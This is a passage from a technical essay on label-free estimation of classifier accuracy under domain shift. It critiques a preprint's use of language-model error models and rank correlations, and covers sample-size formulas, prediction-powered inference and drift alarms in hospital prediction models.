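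The claim holds for the cities. All four language models had higher averages than both baselines, and GPT-4o-mini, Llama, Gemma and the fine-tuned RoBERTa each beat both baselines for every training city.

On the product data, three of the four language models did worse than both baselines, with average correlations below zero. Only Llama and the linear model, a logistic regression on word pairs, beat both. Llama's lead is small, and the label-text score had a higher correlation than Llama for 8 of the 15 training categories, although the printed formula for that score cannot produce these figures.

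GPT-4o-mini allows the closest comparison because it served as both the zero-shot baseline and an error model, whose prompt also included the base classifier's labels and marked examples. Its correlation was higher as an error model than as the baseline for all 15 training cities, but for only one of the 15 training categories, gift cards. So on the reviews, the extra information did not help GPT-4o-mini rank domains and may have made its rankings worse.

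Zero-shot prompting was more consistent than the language models on both datasets. It had the narrowest range of any method, which is unsurprising because its estimates don't change with the training domain.

Two gaps in the preprint make the table harder to interpret. Rammouz and colleagues write that average correlations on the cities were below 0.30 for three baselines, including covariate shift, but they give no figures for covariate shift. They also used four base classifiers and report one correlation per training domain, without explaining how they combined the four.

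The result could depend on how the four classifiers' accuracies are combined. On the products, the average accuracy of the base classifiers ranged from 57.4% to 75.1%. If Rammouz and colleagues ranked all pairs of classifier and domain together, an error model could have scored well just by predicting the lowest accuracy for the weakest classifier, even if its predictions did not reflect any differences between domains. The zero-shot baseline could not have done this, because it gives every classifier the same estimate. Averaging the four accuracies before ranking the domains would avoid that problem, but it would hide cases where a method works for one classifier and fails for another.

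### Accuracy spread

Rammouz and colleagues attribute the weaker results on products to a smaller accuracy spread, the standard deviation of true accuracy across domains. The spread was 2.8 points for the cities (mean accuracy 81%) and 1.5 points for the products (mean accuracy 70%). When the domains' accuracies are this close, a small error in an estimate can change their ranking.

These spreads appear to describe accuracies averaged over the four base classifiers. Pooling the classifiers' separate results would have given larger spreads than those reported, because their overall accuracies alone have a standard deviation of 7.3 points on the products and 3.9 on the cities. The spread for a single classifier may also be larger, because averaging reduces differences that affect only one of them.

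How much does the spread matter? Suppose that an estimator is right on average, but its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $e = 3$ points. Let $s$ be the measured accuracy spread. Part of $s$ is itself random, because each domain has a limited number of labelled texts. With mean accuracy $a$ and $n$ texts per domain, the variance of the underlying accuracies is about

$$V = s^2 - \frac{a(1-a)}{n}.$$

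If the estimator's errors are unrelated to the true accuracies and to the sampling noise, its correlation with measured accuracy is

$$r = \frac{V}{s\sqrt{V + e^2}}.$$

With about 930 tweets per city, the sampling error is 1.3 points, and $V = 2.8^2 - 1.3^2 \approx 6.2$. With 3,000 reviews per category, it is 0.84 points, and $V = 1.5^2 - 0.84^2 \approx 1.55$. So

$$r_{\text{cities}} = \frac{6.2}{2.8\sqrt{6.2+9}} \approx 0.57, \qquad r_{\text{products}} = \frac{1.55}{1.5\sqrt{1.55+9}} \approx 0.32.$$

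The same estimator, with the same three-point error, looks fairly good by correlation on one dataset and poor on the other. These are Pearson correlations. Spearman correlations would be only slightly lower (about 0.55 and 0.30) if accuracies and errors are normally distributed.

Even a perfect estimator of the underlying accuracies ($e = 0$) would reach a correlation of only 0.89 for the cities and 0.83 for the products. Errors in the human labels lower these limits further.

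The same calculation can test whether the narrower spread explains the decline. Llama's correlation of 0.625 on the cities corresponds to a random error of about 2.5 points. With the same error on the products, its correlation should fall to about 0.37, and it was 0.392, so the narrower spread can account for Llama's whole decline. By the same reasoning, Gemma should have had a correlation of about 0.38 on the products and GPT-4o-mini about 0.29, but both were slightly negative. The linear model and the label-text score improved on the products, where a narrower spread should have lowered their correlations. Chance could explain some of these gaps because there are so few domains, but the narrower spread alone does not explain the results well.

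A high correlation can also hide an estimator's failure to rank domains with similar accuracy. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) studied automatic scores that rank summarisation systems in place of human judges. One of these scores, ROUGE-1, counts the words that a machine-written summary shares with a human-written one. When two systems differed by less than half a ROUGE-1 point, the score had almost no relation to which one people preferred. Correlations over all systems were higher because they included many pairs of very unequal quality. An estimator that correctly places Miami above El Paso may likewise be useless for choosing between two cities in the middle of the ranking.

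### A simple cue on the cities

Language models may also have done well on the cities because they could estimate how many tweets were offensive. Offensive-language classifiers tend to miss offensive tweets more often than they wrongly flag inoffensive ones, so they are more accurate in cities with fewer offensive tweets. An estimator that could count offensive tweets could therefore rank the cities better than chance, even if it could not identify any of the classifier's mistakes.

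The original GeoOLID experiments show how far this cue can go. Lwowski and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on an older collection of tweets and measured their accuracy in each city. Averaged over the five, accuracy ranged from 74.2% in El Paso to 85.1% in Miami, with a spread of 2.8 points, the same as in the newer experiments. If we rank the cities by their share of inoffensive tweets and compare this with their ranking by average accuracy, the squared rank differences add up to 220, and

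$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 220}{15 \times 224} = 0.61.$$

This is nearly as high as the averages for Llama and Gemma, and calculating it requires only the share of texts in each class.

The published error rates explain why. These classifiers labelled about 87% of inoffensive tweets correctly, which means that they must have labelled about 66% of offensive ones correctly to reach their overall accuracy. Miami has 22 percentage points more inoffensive tweets than El Paso, so the difference in class frequencies alone should make the classifiers

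$$0.22 \times (87 - 66) \approx 4.5$$

points more accurate there. The actual gap was 10.9 points.

Rammouz and colleagues used other classifiers, so the 0.61 may not carry over exactly. They also did not test whether their language models relied on this cue. But the cue is absent from the product data, where every category has the same share of each class, and three of the four language models failed there. A simple check is to rank the cities by the share of tweets that the base classifier labels inoffensive. If that ranking works as well as Llama's, Llama's ranking is not evidence that it can recognise the classifier's mistakes.

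### How certain is a rank correlation?

A correlation measured on a few domains can be far from the one measured on many. If an estimator's ranking were unrelated to the true one, every order of the domains would be equally likely, including some that correlate strongly with the true ranking. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, a correlation over 15 domains has to reach 0.521, in either direction, to be significant at the 5% level. Leaving out the training domain reduces the number of domains to 14 and raises the threshold to 0.538.

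By this standard, only Llama's and Gemma's averages on the cities are clearly above zero. GPT-4o-mini falls just short at 0.527, and none of the averages on the products comes close. Of the 120 individual correlations for the products (eight methods and 15 training categories), six reach 0.538. A 5% test would produce about six by chance if no method worked, although these six are all positive. The threshold is only a rough guide because each figure may combine four base classifiers.

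An interval shows the uncertainty more directly. The usual approach converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(z) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}}.$$

For Llama on 14 cities, $z = 0.73$ with a standard error of 0.31. The 95% interval for $z$ is 0.12 to 1.34, which converts to correlations from 0.12 to 0.87. Zero-shot prompting has a correlation of 0.253, with an interval from -0.34 to 0.70. Deutsch and colleagues cite a similarly wide interval, from -0.09 to 0.84, for a summarisation score tested on 16 systems, although they used a different rank correlation, Kendall's tau.

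If the errors of Llama and zero-shot prompting were unrelated, a study would need about 40 domains for a gap as large as theirs to reach significance. It could need fewer in practice because both methods rank the same cities, so a city with an unusual accuracy affects both correlations.

Averaging over 15 training cities does not reduce the uncertainty much, because any two training runs share 13 of their 14 test cities, along with the same tweets and labels. Fifteen independent tests on 14 cities each would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.27, but the 15 zero-shot correlations have a standard deviation of 0.02 because they are nearly the same test repeated 15 times. The narrow ranges in the table therefore show only that the choice of training city made little difference to some methods, which might perform differently on 15 other cities.

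Gemma's correlations of 0.707 for Houston and 0.562 for Memphis are weak evidence that ranking works better when accuracies differ more, though Rammouz and colleagues cite them for this. Houston and Memphis are the training cities, and the test cities are almost the same in both cases. The difference between the two correlations could also easily be due to chance.

The true ranking is also uncertain. With about 930 tweets per city, two cities with accuracies near 81% must differ by about 3.5 points for the difference to be significant. If the spread is 2.8 points, two randomly chosen cities differ by only 3.2 points on average, so ranking the same cities again with new labelled tweets would give a somewhat different order. By the calculation above, two such rankings would have a correlation of about $6.2/7.84 = 0.79$ for the cities and $1.55/2.25 = 0.69$ for the products.

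More unlabelled texts can make the estimates more precise, but not the true accuracies. When Deutsch and colleagues computed the automatic scores on all 11,490 available documents, instead of the 100 that people had judged, their intervals narrowed by 51% on average for one dataset and 16% for the other. GeoOLID also has about five million unlabelled tweets from the same cities as its labelled ones. Researchers would first have to filter these with the word lists used to select the labelled tweets, because the labelled tweets contain far more swearing than an ordinary sample would.

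### Injecting errors

Rammouz and colleagues also varied accuracy spread artificially to test its effect. They started with entirely correct predictions in one domain and added more errors in each further domain, so that true accuracy fell step by step. They placed the errors either at random or only on texts where the error model had originally predicted a mistake, and they varied the size of the steps. They show results for classifiers trained on Detroit tweets and on software reviews.

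With random errors, the correlations rose gradually as the accuracy gaps widened. When the errors matched the error model's predictions, the correlations were more stable and stayed higher as the gaps narrowed. Overall, Rammouz and colleagues report that the correlations rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

The algebra of label checking explains both results. If an error model flags a share $r$ of the wrong labels and a share $u$ of the correct ones, its estimate for a domain with true accuracy $a$ is

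$$\hat A = 1 - r(1-a) - ua = (1-r) + (r-u)\,a.$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $u = 0.1$, a gap of 10 points between two domains becomes 4 points in the estimates, and a gap of 20 points becomes 8. Wider gaps make ranking easier because, if $r$ and $u$ vary a little from domain to domain, that variation is more likely to reverse the order of the domains when the estimated gap is 4 points than when it is 8.

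Placing the errors where the error model predicts them raises $r$. At $r = 0.9$, the 10-point gap becomes an 8-point gap in the estimates. But this version of the experiment nearly assumes its conclusion. It shows that an error model ranks domains well if the classifier makes the mistakes that the model predicts, and a user would still have to check whether it does.

The random version is also easier than real use. A randomly chosen review is usually clear, so a wrong label is easy to spot, such as "positive" on a review that reads "broke after one day". Real classifiers make more of their mistakes on ambiguous texts, where an error model is also more likely to be wrong. The experiment also makes sense only if the error model rechecked the labels after they were altered, since otherwise its estimates could not reflect the added errors. The preprint does not state whether it did.

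### Accuracy on single texts is a poor guide

Researchers cannot choose an error model just by how often it correctly judges a single prediction. The table shows this accuracy for the five error models with published figures. The first row is an error model that calls every prediction correct, so its accuracy is the average accuracy of the base classifiers.

| Error model | Accuracy, cities | Accuracy, products |
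|---|---|---|
| Always answers "correct" | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Linear model | 82.5% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.7% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.4% | 37.2% |

On the cities, the linear model was far more accurate than Llama at judging individual predictions, but its rank correlation was 0.126, compared with 0.625 for Llama. Qwen had the same accuracy as Llama but half the correlation. All four language models were less accurate than always answering "correct", a rule that cannot rank the cities because it gives each one the same estimate. The linear model beat that rule by only 1.4 points, so it may have labeled few predictions as incorrect.

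On the products, the linear model and Llama were the two most accurate error models and also had the highest correlations. Rammouz and colleagues conclude that better error models support more trustworthy evaluation, which fits the results on the products but not on the cities. They also credit GPT-4o-mini with one of the two highest accuracies, but both belong to the linear model.

Llama's results on the cities show how a method can rank well and estimate badly. Take 100 predictions, of which 81.1 are correct on average. Llama judged 35.6 of them wrongly, and its F1 score for one of the two classes was 0.728. That class must be "correct", because at this accuracy the F1 for "error" could not exceed 0.52. If Llama accepted $c$ of the correct predictions, then

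$$\frac{2c}{2c + 35.6} = 0.728, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = 47.6.$$

Llama therefore accepted about 48 of the 81 correct predictions and only about two of the 19 wrong ones, which put its estimated accuracy at about 50%, some 31 points too low. The same calculation gives an estimate of about 59% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are approximate because they treat averages over many tests as if they came from a single test, but Llama's error is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were somewhat off.

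In the formula above, Llama had $r \approx 0.89$ and $u \approx 0.41$. It wrongly flagged about two fifths of the correct labels, but if this rate was similar in every city, the order of the cities would not change.

The F1 scores for Gemma and Qwen on the cities, 0.487 and 0.203, presumably refer to the class "error". They cannot refer to "correct", as the other two models' scores do, because the accuracies of Gemma and Qwen imply F1 scores of at least 0.76 and 0.72 for that class. The reported scores therefore do not support the suggestion by Rammouz and colleagues that Gemma and Qwen were worse than the other two.

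### Rules for a fair comparison

Every method should receive the same information. In these experiments, the error models had source examples marked as correct or wrong, and the two baselines did not. A better result for the error models could therefore come from the extra labels rather than the method. Reweighting and the drift regression of Chang and colleagues both use labelled source data, so either would have been a closer match. Hidden labels from the target domains must not influence any choice, such as whether to use word pairs or single words.

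The same rule applies even more strongly to estimators that learn from many labelled datasets. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on pairs of a shift description and a known accuracy, then adapts it to each new model with another labelled dataset. Comparing this evaluator with a method that has labels from only one domain would mostly measure the value of the extra datasets. If a method adds a new source of evidence, such as the large general-purpose model in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, researchers can replace that source with random numbers and see how much performance drops.

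The comparison should include the forecast that accuracy stays at its source level, which is hard to beat when domains are similar. If the training city is no easier for the classifier than the others, this forecast would have a mean absolute error of about 3.2 points on the cities and 1.7 on the products. Llama's error on the cities was about ten times as large. The forecast cannot rank target domains because it is the same for all of them. A test of ranking therefore needs a separate simple baseline, which on GeoOLID could be the share of tweets that the base classifier labels inoffensive.

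The comparison should also include an estimator based on the base classifier's own confidence, which could well compete with an error model. Rammouz and colleagues collected confidence scores where they were available but did not test average confidence or a confidence threshold as an estimator. In *Ranked from Within*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2025) used nine benchmarks to compare 47 models that answer questions about images, and found that uncertainty scores from the models' own output probabilities ranked them reliably without labels. That study ranked models on a given dataset. Because Rammouz and colleagues instead ranked datasets for given models, their results do not directly support their suggestion that the method can guide model selection.

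Researchers should report the mean absolute error and the rank correlation separately for each base classifier, along with the accuracy spread and the number of labelled texts per domain. A reader can then calculate, as above, what correlation to expect from an estimator with a given error, and judge whether a low correlation reflects a poor method or a hard test.

Finally, each correlation needs an interval, since it is only a point estimate of the correlation that would hold across similar domains, as *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) stresses for summarisation scores. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends resampling the test data to obtain an interval for the difference between two systems. It warns that the interval will be too narrow if the samples depend on each other and the resampling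 ignores this. Tweets from one city share topics and slang, so the unit to resample is the city. For 14 test cities, the procedure is:

1. Draw 14 cities at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the rank correlation of both methods on this draw, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

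When averaging over training domains, researchers should use the same draw of test cities for every training run, because the runs share those cities. With only 14 cities, the interval will be rough. If it includes zero, the experiment does not show which method ranks better, however large the difference between the two averages.

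## Failure conditions and how to check an estimate

The table is for someone who already has an accuracy estimate and wants to know what could be wrong with it.

| Condition | Baselines affected | Direction of the error | Visible symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept shift | All | Either way; too high if the classifier's old cues now mislead it | None in the unlabelled texts | Label a random target sample |
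| No overlap between domains | Reweighting; drift regression and error models have to extrapolate | Either way | Near-perfect domain classifier, small effective sample size, raw weights averaging below 1 | Label some target texts that resemble nothing in the source |
| Overconfidence | Average confidence, difference of confidences (DoC), thresholding, a language model's average confidence | Too high | Often none; sometimes high confidence on texts with high drift scores | Test on held-out source subdomains, then label some confident target predictions |
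| Language model weak at the task, or sharing the classifier's errors | Zero-shot prompting, prompted error models | Label comparison is too low if the model is weak, too high if it shares many errors | Low accuracy on source texts, or mistakes on the same texts as the classifier | Compare both models' mistakes on source labels, then on target labels |
| Domains of nearly equal accuracy | All, when used for ranking | No typical direction; the order is unreliable | Estimates closer together than the estimator's usual error | Compare the gaps with its errors on held-out subdomains |

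Two of the checks below need only data the user already has, so they come first. Neither can rule out concept shift, because doing so requires target labels.

### Predicting held-out parts of the source

Labelled source data often contain subdomains, such as product categories, cities or months. A user can treat one of them as if it were the target:

1. Remove one subdomain from the source data and train the base classifier on the rest.
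2. Estimate accuracy on the removed subdomain without its labels. Everything that the estimator learns from labels, such as a threshold or the examples in a prompt, has to come from the remaining subdomains.
3. Compare the estimate with the true accuracy, and with the forecast that accuracy stays the same.
4. Repeat this for every subdomain, and record the largest error as well as the average.

*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) ran a large test of this kind on language models that answer science and mathematics questions. It trained its estimator on every group of one to four benchmarks out of ten, 385 groups in all, and each time predicted accuracy on the remaining benchmarks. Trying so many groups shows how much an estimator's error depends on which labelled data the user has.

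Most users have far fewer subdomains. If an estimator comes within five points of the true accuracy on all ten of a user's subdomains, it could still miss by more than five points on up to 26% of target domains, even if those are drawn at random from the same pool. This is the 95% confidence bound, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$.

Real targets also tend to be farther from the training data than any subdomain held out from the source. Moreo's results for BERT show how this can mislead someone choosing between estimators. DoC did much better than average confidence when BERT was trained on film reviews, so a user would have chosen DoC. But when BERT was trained on Yelp reviews and moved to film reviews, DoC was off by 6.2 points and average confidence by about 4. A user can at least check whether the target's drift score lies within the range of the held-out subdomains. If it doesn't, the test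 on those subdomains is weak evidence of how well the estimator will do on the target.

Passing the held-out test doesn't show that an estimator will work under concept shift, because the test uses only source labels. In the review example, the source data are the same whether true accuracy is 80% or 68%, so the test gives the same result in both cases. If the relationship between text and label varies among the source subdomains, the test may detect an estimator that fails on some of them. But success on those subdomains is evidence only about the changes they contain.

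### Comparing estimators with different assumptions

If two estimators disagree, at least one of them is wrong by at least half the gap between them. The four confidence and agreement estimates calculated earlier for one classifier were 86%, 83%, 77% and 81%. The highest and lowest differ by 9 points, so whatever the true accuracy is, at least one estimate is off by 4.5 points or more.

Agreement between estimates is less informative than disagreement. In the earlier example of an overconfident classifier, average confidence, DoC and thresholding all estimated accuracy at about 92% because they relied on the same confidences, but true accuracy was 84%. Reweighting and an error model also agree automatically if both use only the length of a review.

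The same problem affects two copies of a classifier. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that copies with the same training data and design may make the same mistakes under a shift. If they do, their agreement doesn't independently confirm a high average confidence, because both can result from the same error.

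A better comparison uses methods that draw on different evidence, such as reweighting (source labels and target inputs), thresholding (the classifier's confidence) and label comparison (a language model's knowledge). Suppose these give 80%, 81% and 79%. Their agreement makes missing overlap or overconfidence a less likely problem, since either would probably have moved one estimate more than the others. But the true accuracy could still be 68%, because the first two methods assume that the source labels remain a guide to the target, and the language model may label long lists of faults as the old annotators did.

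### Labelling a random target sample

Measuring accuracy on a random sample of labelled target texts avoids all of these assumptions. Annotators must apply the target domain's own standards, because labels that follow the old conventions would hide a concept shift. Labelling only the texts that an error model flagged would measure accuracy on those texts alone.

For a classifier with accuracy $a$, the number of labels needed for a 95% interval of $h$ on either side is about

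$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{h^2}, \qquad \frac{3.84 \times 0.16}{0.05^2} \approx 246.$$

So at 80% accuracy, about 250 labels give an interval of five points either side. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels.

Far fewer labels are enough to match many of the label-free estimates. If a sample's errors follow a normal distribution, their average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard error. To match an estimator with a mean absolute error of $m$, a user therefore needs

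$$n = \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

labels. FRAP with CLIP, which had the lowest average error in the main comparison of image estimators described earlier, was off by 6.5 points. At 80% accuracy, 24 labels do as well. Matching DoC's average error of 3.7 points in Moreo's review experiments takes about 75, and matching the 1.6 points that thresholding achieved on Amazon reviews takes about 400. Label-free estimates therefore save the most labelling where the shift is mild, which is also where the forecast of no change is hardest to beat.

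An estimate from 24 labels is still rough, but the user knows its margin of error, which is about 16 points either side. FRAP's error averaged 6.5 points across 18 test settings but was nearly twice that on handwritten digits, and the user could not have told from the unlabelled data which error to expect.

Ranking domains takes many more labels. The sampling errors of both domains add up, so for two domains that differ by $d$ the formula becomes

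$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 2a(1-a)}{d^2}, \qquad \frac{3.84 \times 0.42}{0.015^2} \approx 7{,}200.$$

When two domains differ by 1.5 points at 70% accuracy, roughly 7,000 labels in each thus give only about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 14,700 labels in each. The experiments by Rammouz and colleagues used 3,000 labelled reviews per product category, well below both figures.

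Choosing between two classifiers on the same target texts requires people to label far fewer texts, because texts on which the classifiers agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 10% of texts and one is 1.5 points more accurate. The difference then reaches the same level of significance with about 1,700 texts, of which people need to label only the 170 or so on which the classifiers disagree.

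These formulas assume that each label is a separate piece of evidence. Five tweets by one author are not, because a classifier that misreads the author's sarcasm once will probably do so again. If the correlation between hits and misses within an author is 0.2, then 250 tweets from 50 authors are worth only

$$\frac{250}{1 + (5-1) \times 0.2} \approx 139$$

independent ones, and the interval widens from 5 to 6.7 points either side. Many published results give no interval at all. In an informal search of psychology articles that report performance figures for language models, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

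### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

A user who can afford 250 human labels can often get more from them by adding machine judgments on thousands of other texts. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does this by measuring the machine's error on the human sample and subtracting it. For text $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if a person finds the base classifier's label correct and 0 otherwise. Let $f_i$ be 1 if a machine judge, such as a language model or an error model, accepts the label. With $n$ human-checked texts and $N$ texts that only the machine has judged, the estimate is

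$$\hat A_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i).$$

Take a classifier with 80% accuracy and a judge like Llama 3.3 70B in Tsymbalov's test of label checking, which accepted 97.4% of correct labels and 54% of wrong ones. On 10,000 target texts it accepts 8,870 labels, so counting its approvals gives 88.7%. People then check 250 other target texts, drawn at random, and find 196 labels correct, while Llama accepts 218 of the 250. The estimate is

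$$0.887 + \frac{196 - 218}{250} = 0.887 - 0.088 = 79.9\%.$$

The estimate is correct on average over many samples, however bad the judge is. Unlike the correction for label checking, it doesn't require Llama's acceptance rates to be the same on the target as on the source, because the human-labeled sample comes from the target.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a real example with the language model Qwen 2.5, which answered 73.5% of a set of mathematics questions correctly. Using Mistral Large as the judge gave an estimate of 82.2%, with an interval from 79.8% to 84.5% that excludes the true value. PPI++, an adjusted version of PPI, gave 75.2%, with an interval from 69.5% to 80.7%. The judge's scores alone also put Qwen significantly ahead of another model, Gemma 3, by 4.6 points, when Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead. With PPI++, the estimated difference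 was 0.9 points, and its interval included zero.

#### When the machine labels make the estimate worse

PPI removes the judge's bias but can add random error. An estimate from the human labels alone has variance $\mathrm{Var}(y)/n$, while PPI with a very large $N$ has variance $\mathrm{Var}(y-f)/n$. With Llama's acceptance rates, PPI narrows the interval for 250 labels from ±5.0 to ±4.3 points, the width that 330 human labels would give without the judge. With Qwen2.5 32B's rates in the same test, the interval widens to ±5.2 points, which is worse than using the human labels alone. Qwen's approval rate was closer than Llama's to the classifier's true accuracy, but PPI gains precision only if the judge is right on individual texts.

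PPI++ reduces this risk by multiplying the machine's contribution by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\hat A_{\mathrm{PPI++}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the human sample, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PPI. The best values are about 0.7 for Llama and 0.45 for Qwen, which give intervals of ±4.1 and ±4.4 points, so both judges now narrow the interval compared with using the human sample alone.

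The developers of PPI++ wrote that it always improves on the human labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only for large samples. The user has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same few human labels, and a bad estimate of $\lambda$ adds error of its own. For normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the human labels only if the correlation between human and machine labels exceeds

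$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}.$$

This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels, 0.14 for 50 and 0.06 for 250. Llama's correlation in the example is about 0.55, well above all three. Right-or-wrong labels are not normally distributed, and for them Mani and colleagues derive an exact calculation that depends on the judge's accuracy. With 20 labels in their illustration, no method was best across the whole plausible range of judges, but with 50 labels PPI++ was.

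Using PPI++ with a poor judge usually does little harm. For normally distributed data and 20 human labels, a judge whose labels are pure noise raises the variance by about 5%. A more serious problem is that the usual intervals are too narrow when the same human labels are used to set $\lambda$ and compute the estimate. To fix this, one can split the human labels in half, compute $\lambda$ on one half and the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. Splitting makes $\lambda$ less precise, so the minimum correlation needed for PPI++ to help rises to $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, or 0.35 for 20 labels.

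The possible gain from PPI is also limited. Tenzer and colleagues note that it helps mainly when there are many unlabelled items and the predictor is fairly accurate. With a correlation of 0.55, even a perfect choice of $\lambda$ makes 250 human labels only about as informative as 360 would be without PPI.

### Do drift alarms coincide with lost accuracy?

Many organisations never estimate accuracy on new data and instead investigate when a drift score passes a limit. Leest and colleagues write that engineers rely on such alarms even though the alarms correlate weakly with losses in performance. Most of the recent field evidence comes from hospitals, where the true outcome eventually becomes known. None of the studies below tests a text classifier under a change of domain.

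A common alarm is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how often each value of a feature occurs:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_k \big(p_T(k) - p_S(k)\big)\log\frac{p_T(k)}{p_S(k)}.$$

Users often treat PSI values above 0.25 as a large change. In the review example, the PSI for length is 0.72 whether accuracy has fallen to 80% or to 68%.

Some studies did find drift and performance losses together. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* followed a model that predicts which children a hospital will admit. Covariate drift increased from January 2022. Between 2019 and 2024, the model's AUC (the probability that it gives an admitted child a higher risk than a child sent home) fell from 0.852 to 0.799. Its calibration error rose much more, from 2.73 to 10.6, because the model increasingly underestimated the risk of children it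 already rated as high-risk. An estimator that averages the model's probabilities would have inherited that error. With weekly retraining, the AUC fell only from 0.851 to 0.838.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied more than 40,000 patients of a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. They grouped the years by the similarity of their data and, separately, by how well models trained in one year predicted deaths in another. The association between the two groupings was statistically significant, and the main break in the data came when the hospital switched to a new system of diagnosis codes. The evidence for a general link is weaker than the significance test suggests, because the test treats the twelve years as independent. It would also give a *p*-value of 0.01 for two unrelated series that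 each changed once, one after the seventh year and the other after the eighth.

The largest of these studies, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), had mixed results. It tested a label-free alarm on records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts death within two weeks. The alarm compares the model's outputs on previous and new patients. A change in how often one hospital ordered certain blood tests set it off, and AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. Moving the model from community to academic hospitals also set off the alarm, but the effect on performance varied by age. AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older and rose by 0.07 for younger patients. For the younger group, however, a second measure, which gives more weight to how many of the flagged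 patients actually die, fell by 0.26. Whether that shift did harm depends on the patient group and the performance measure, and the alarm does not reflect either of them.

The alarm also missed some changes. It detected no shift when two hospitals replaced a heart test with a more sensitive version. It also detected none for the pandemic as a whole, although a moving two-week window did detect one in April 2020, during the first wave.

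Performance can fall sharply while most features look stable. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports a model whose AUC fell from 0.924 in cross-validation on 2020–2023 data to 0.586 on patients from 2024. Only three features had a PSI above 0.20. The share of infections that resisted all the drugs had halved, from 75.7% to 37.6%, which a user without labels could not have measured directly. The 2024 group had only 60 patients, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but even the upper end of the interval for the later AUC (0.468 to 0.695) is far below 0.924.

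Accuracy can also rise under shift. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, a model that predicts income was 9.5 points more accurate on the shifted data, which contained women, than on the original data, which contained men. A drift alarm can also be on too often to be useful. In a six-year simulation of emergency admissions, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found that the PSI for patients' main complaint exceeded 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters, so an alarm set at that threshold would not help a hospital decide when to check the model.

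*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* explains these results by separating three questions: whether the data changed, whether the change affects information the classifier uses, and whether it worsens a particular measure of performance. Most drift alarms detect only whether the data changed. The 2026 review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* found only two sources that monitored concept shift.

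Repeated testing increases the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every day for 30 days on data that haven't changed, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the days are independent. Testing 20 features every day would produce about 30 false alarms on average in that month. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. In simulated 30-day monitoring, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that the correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive to real drift.

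A drift alarm can still help a team decide when to label more texts. If the team checks 250 random texts whenever the drift score jumps, it will know accuracy to within about five percentage points each time. It also needs to check some texts on a fixed schedule, since a concept shift may never set off the alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) bases the alarm on the model's estimated error instead of its inputs, so that a shift counts as harmful only if performance falls too far below its normal level.
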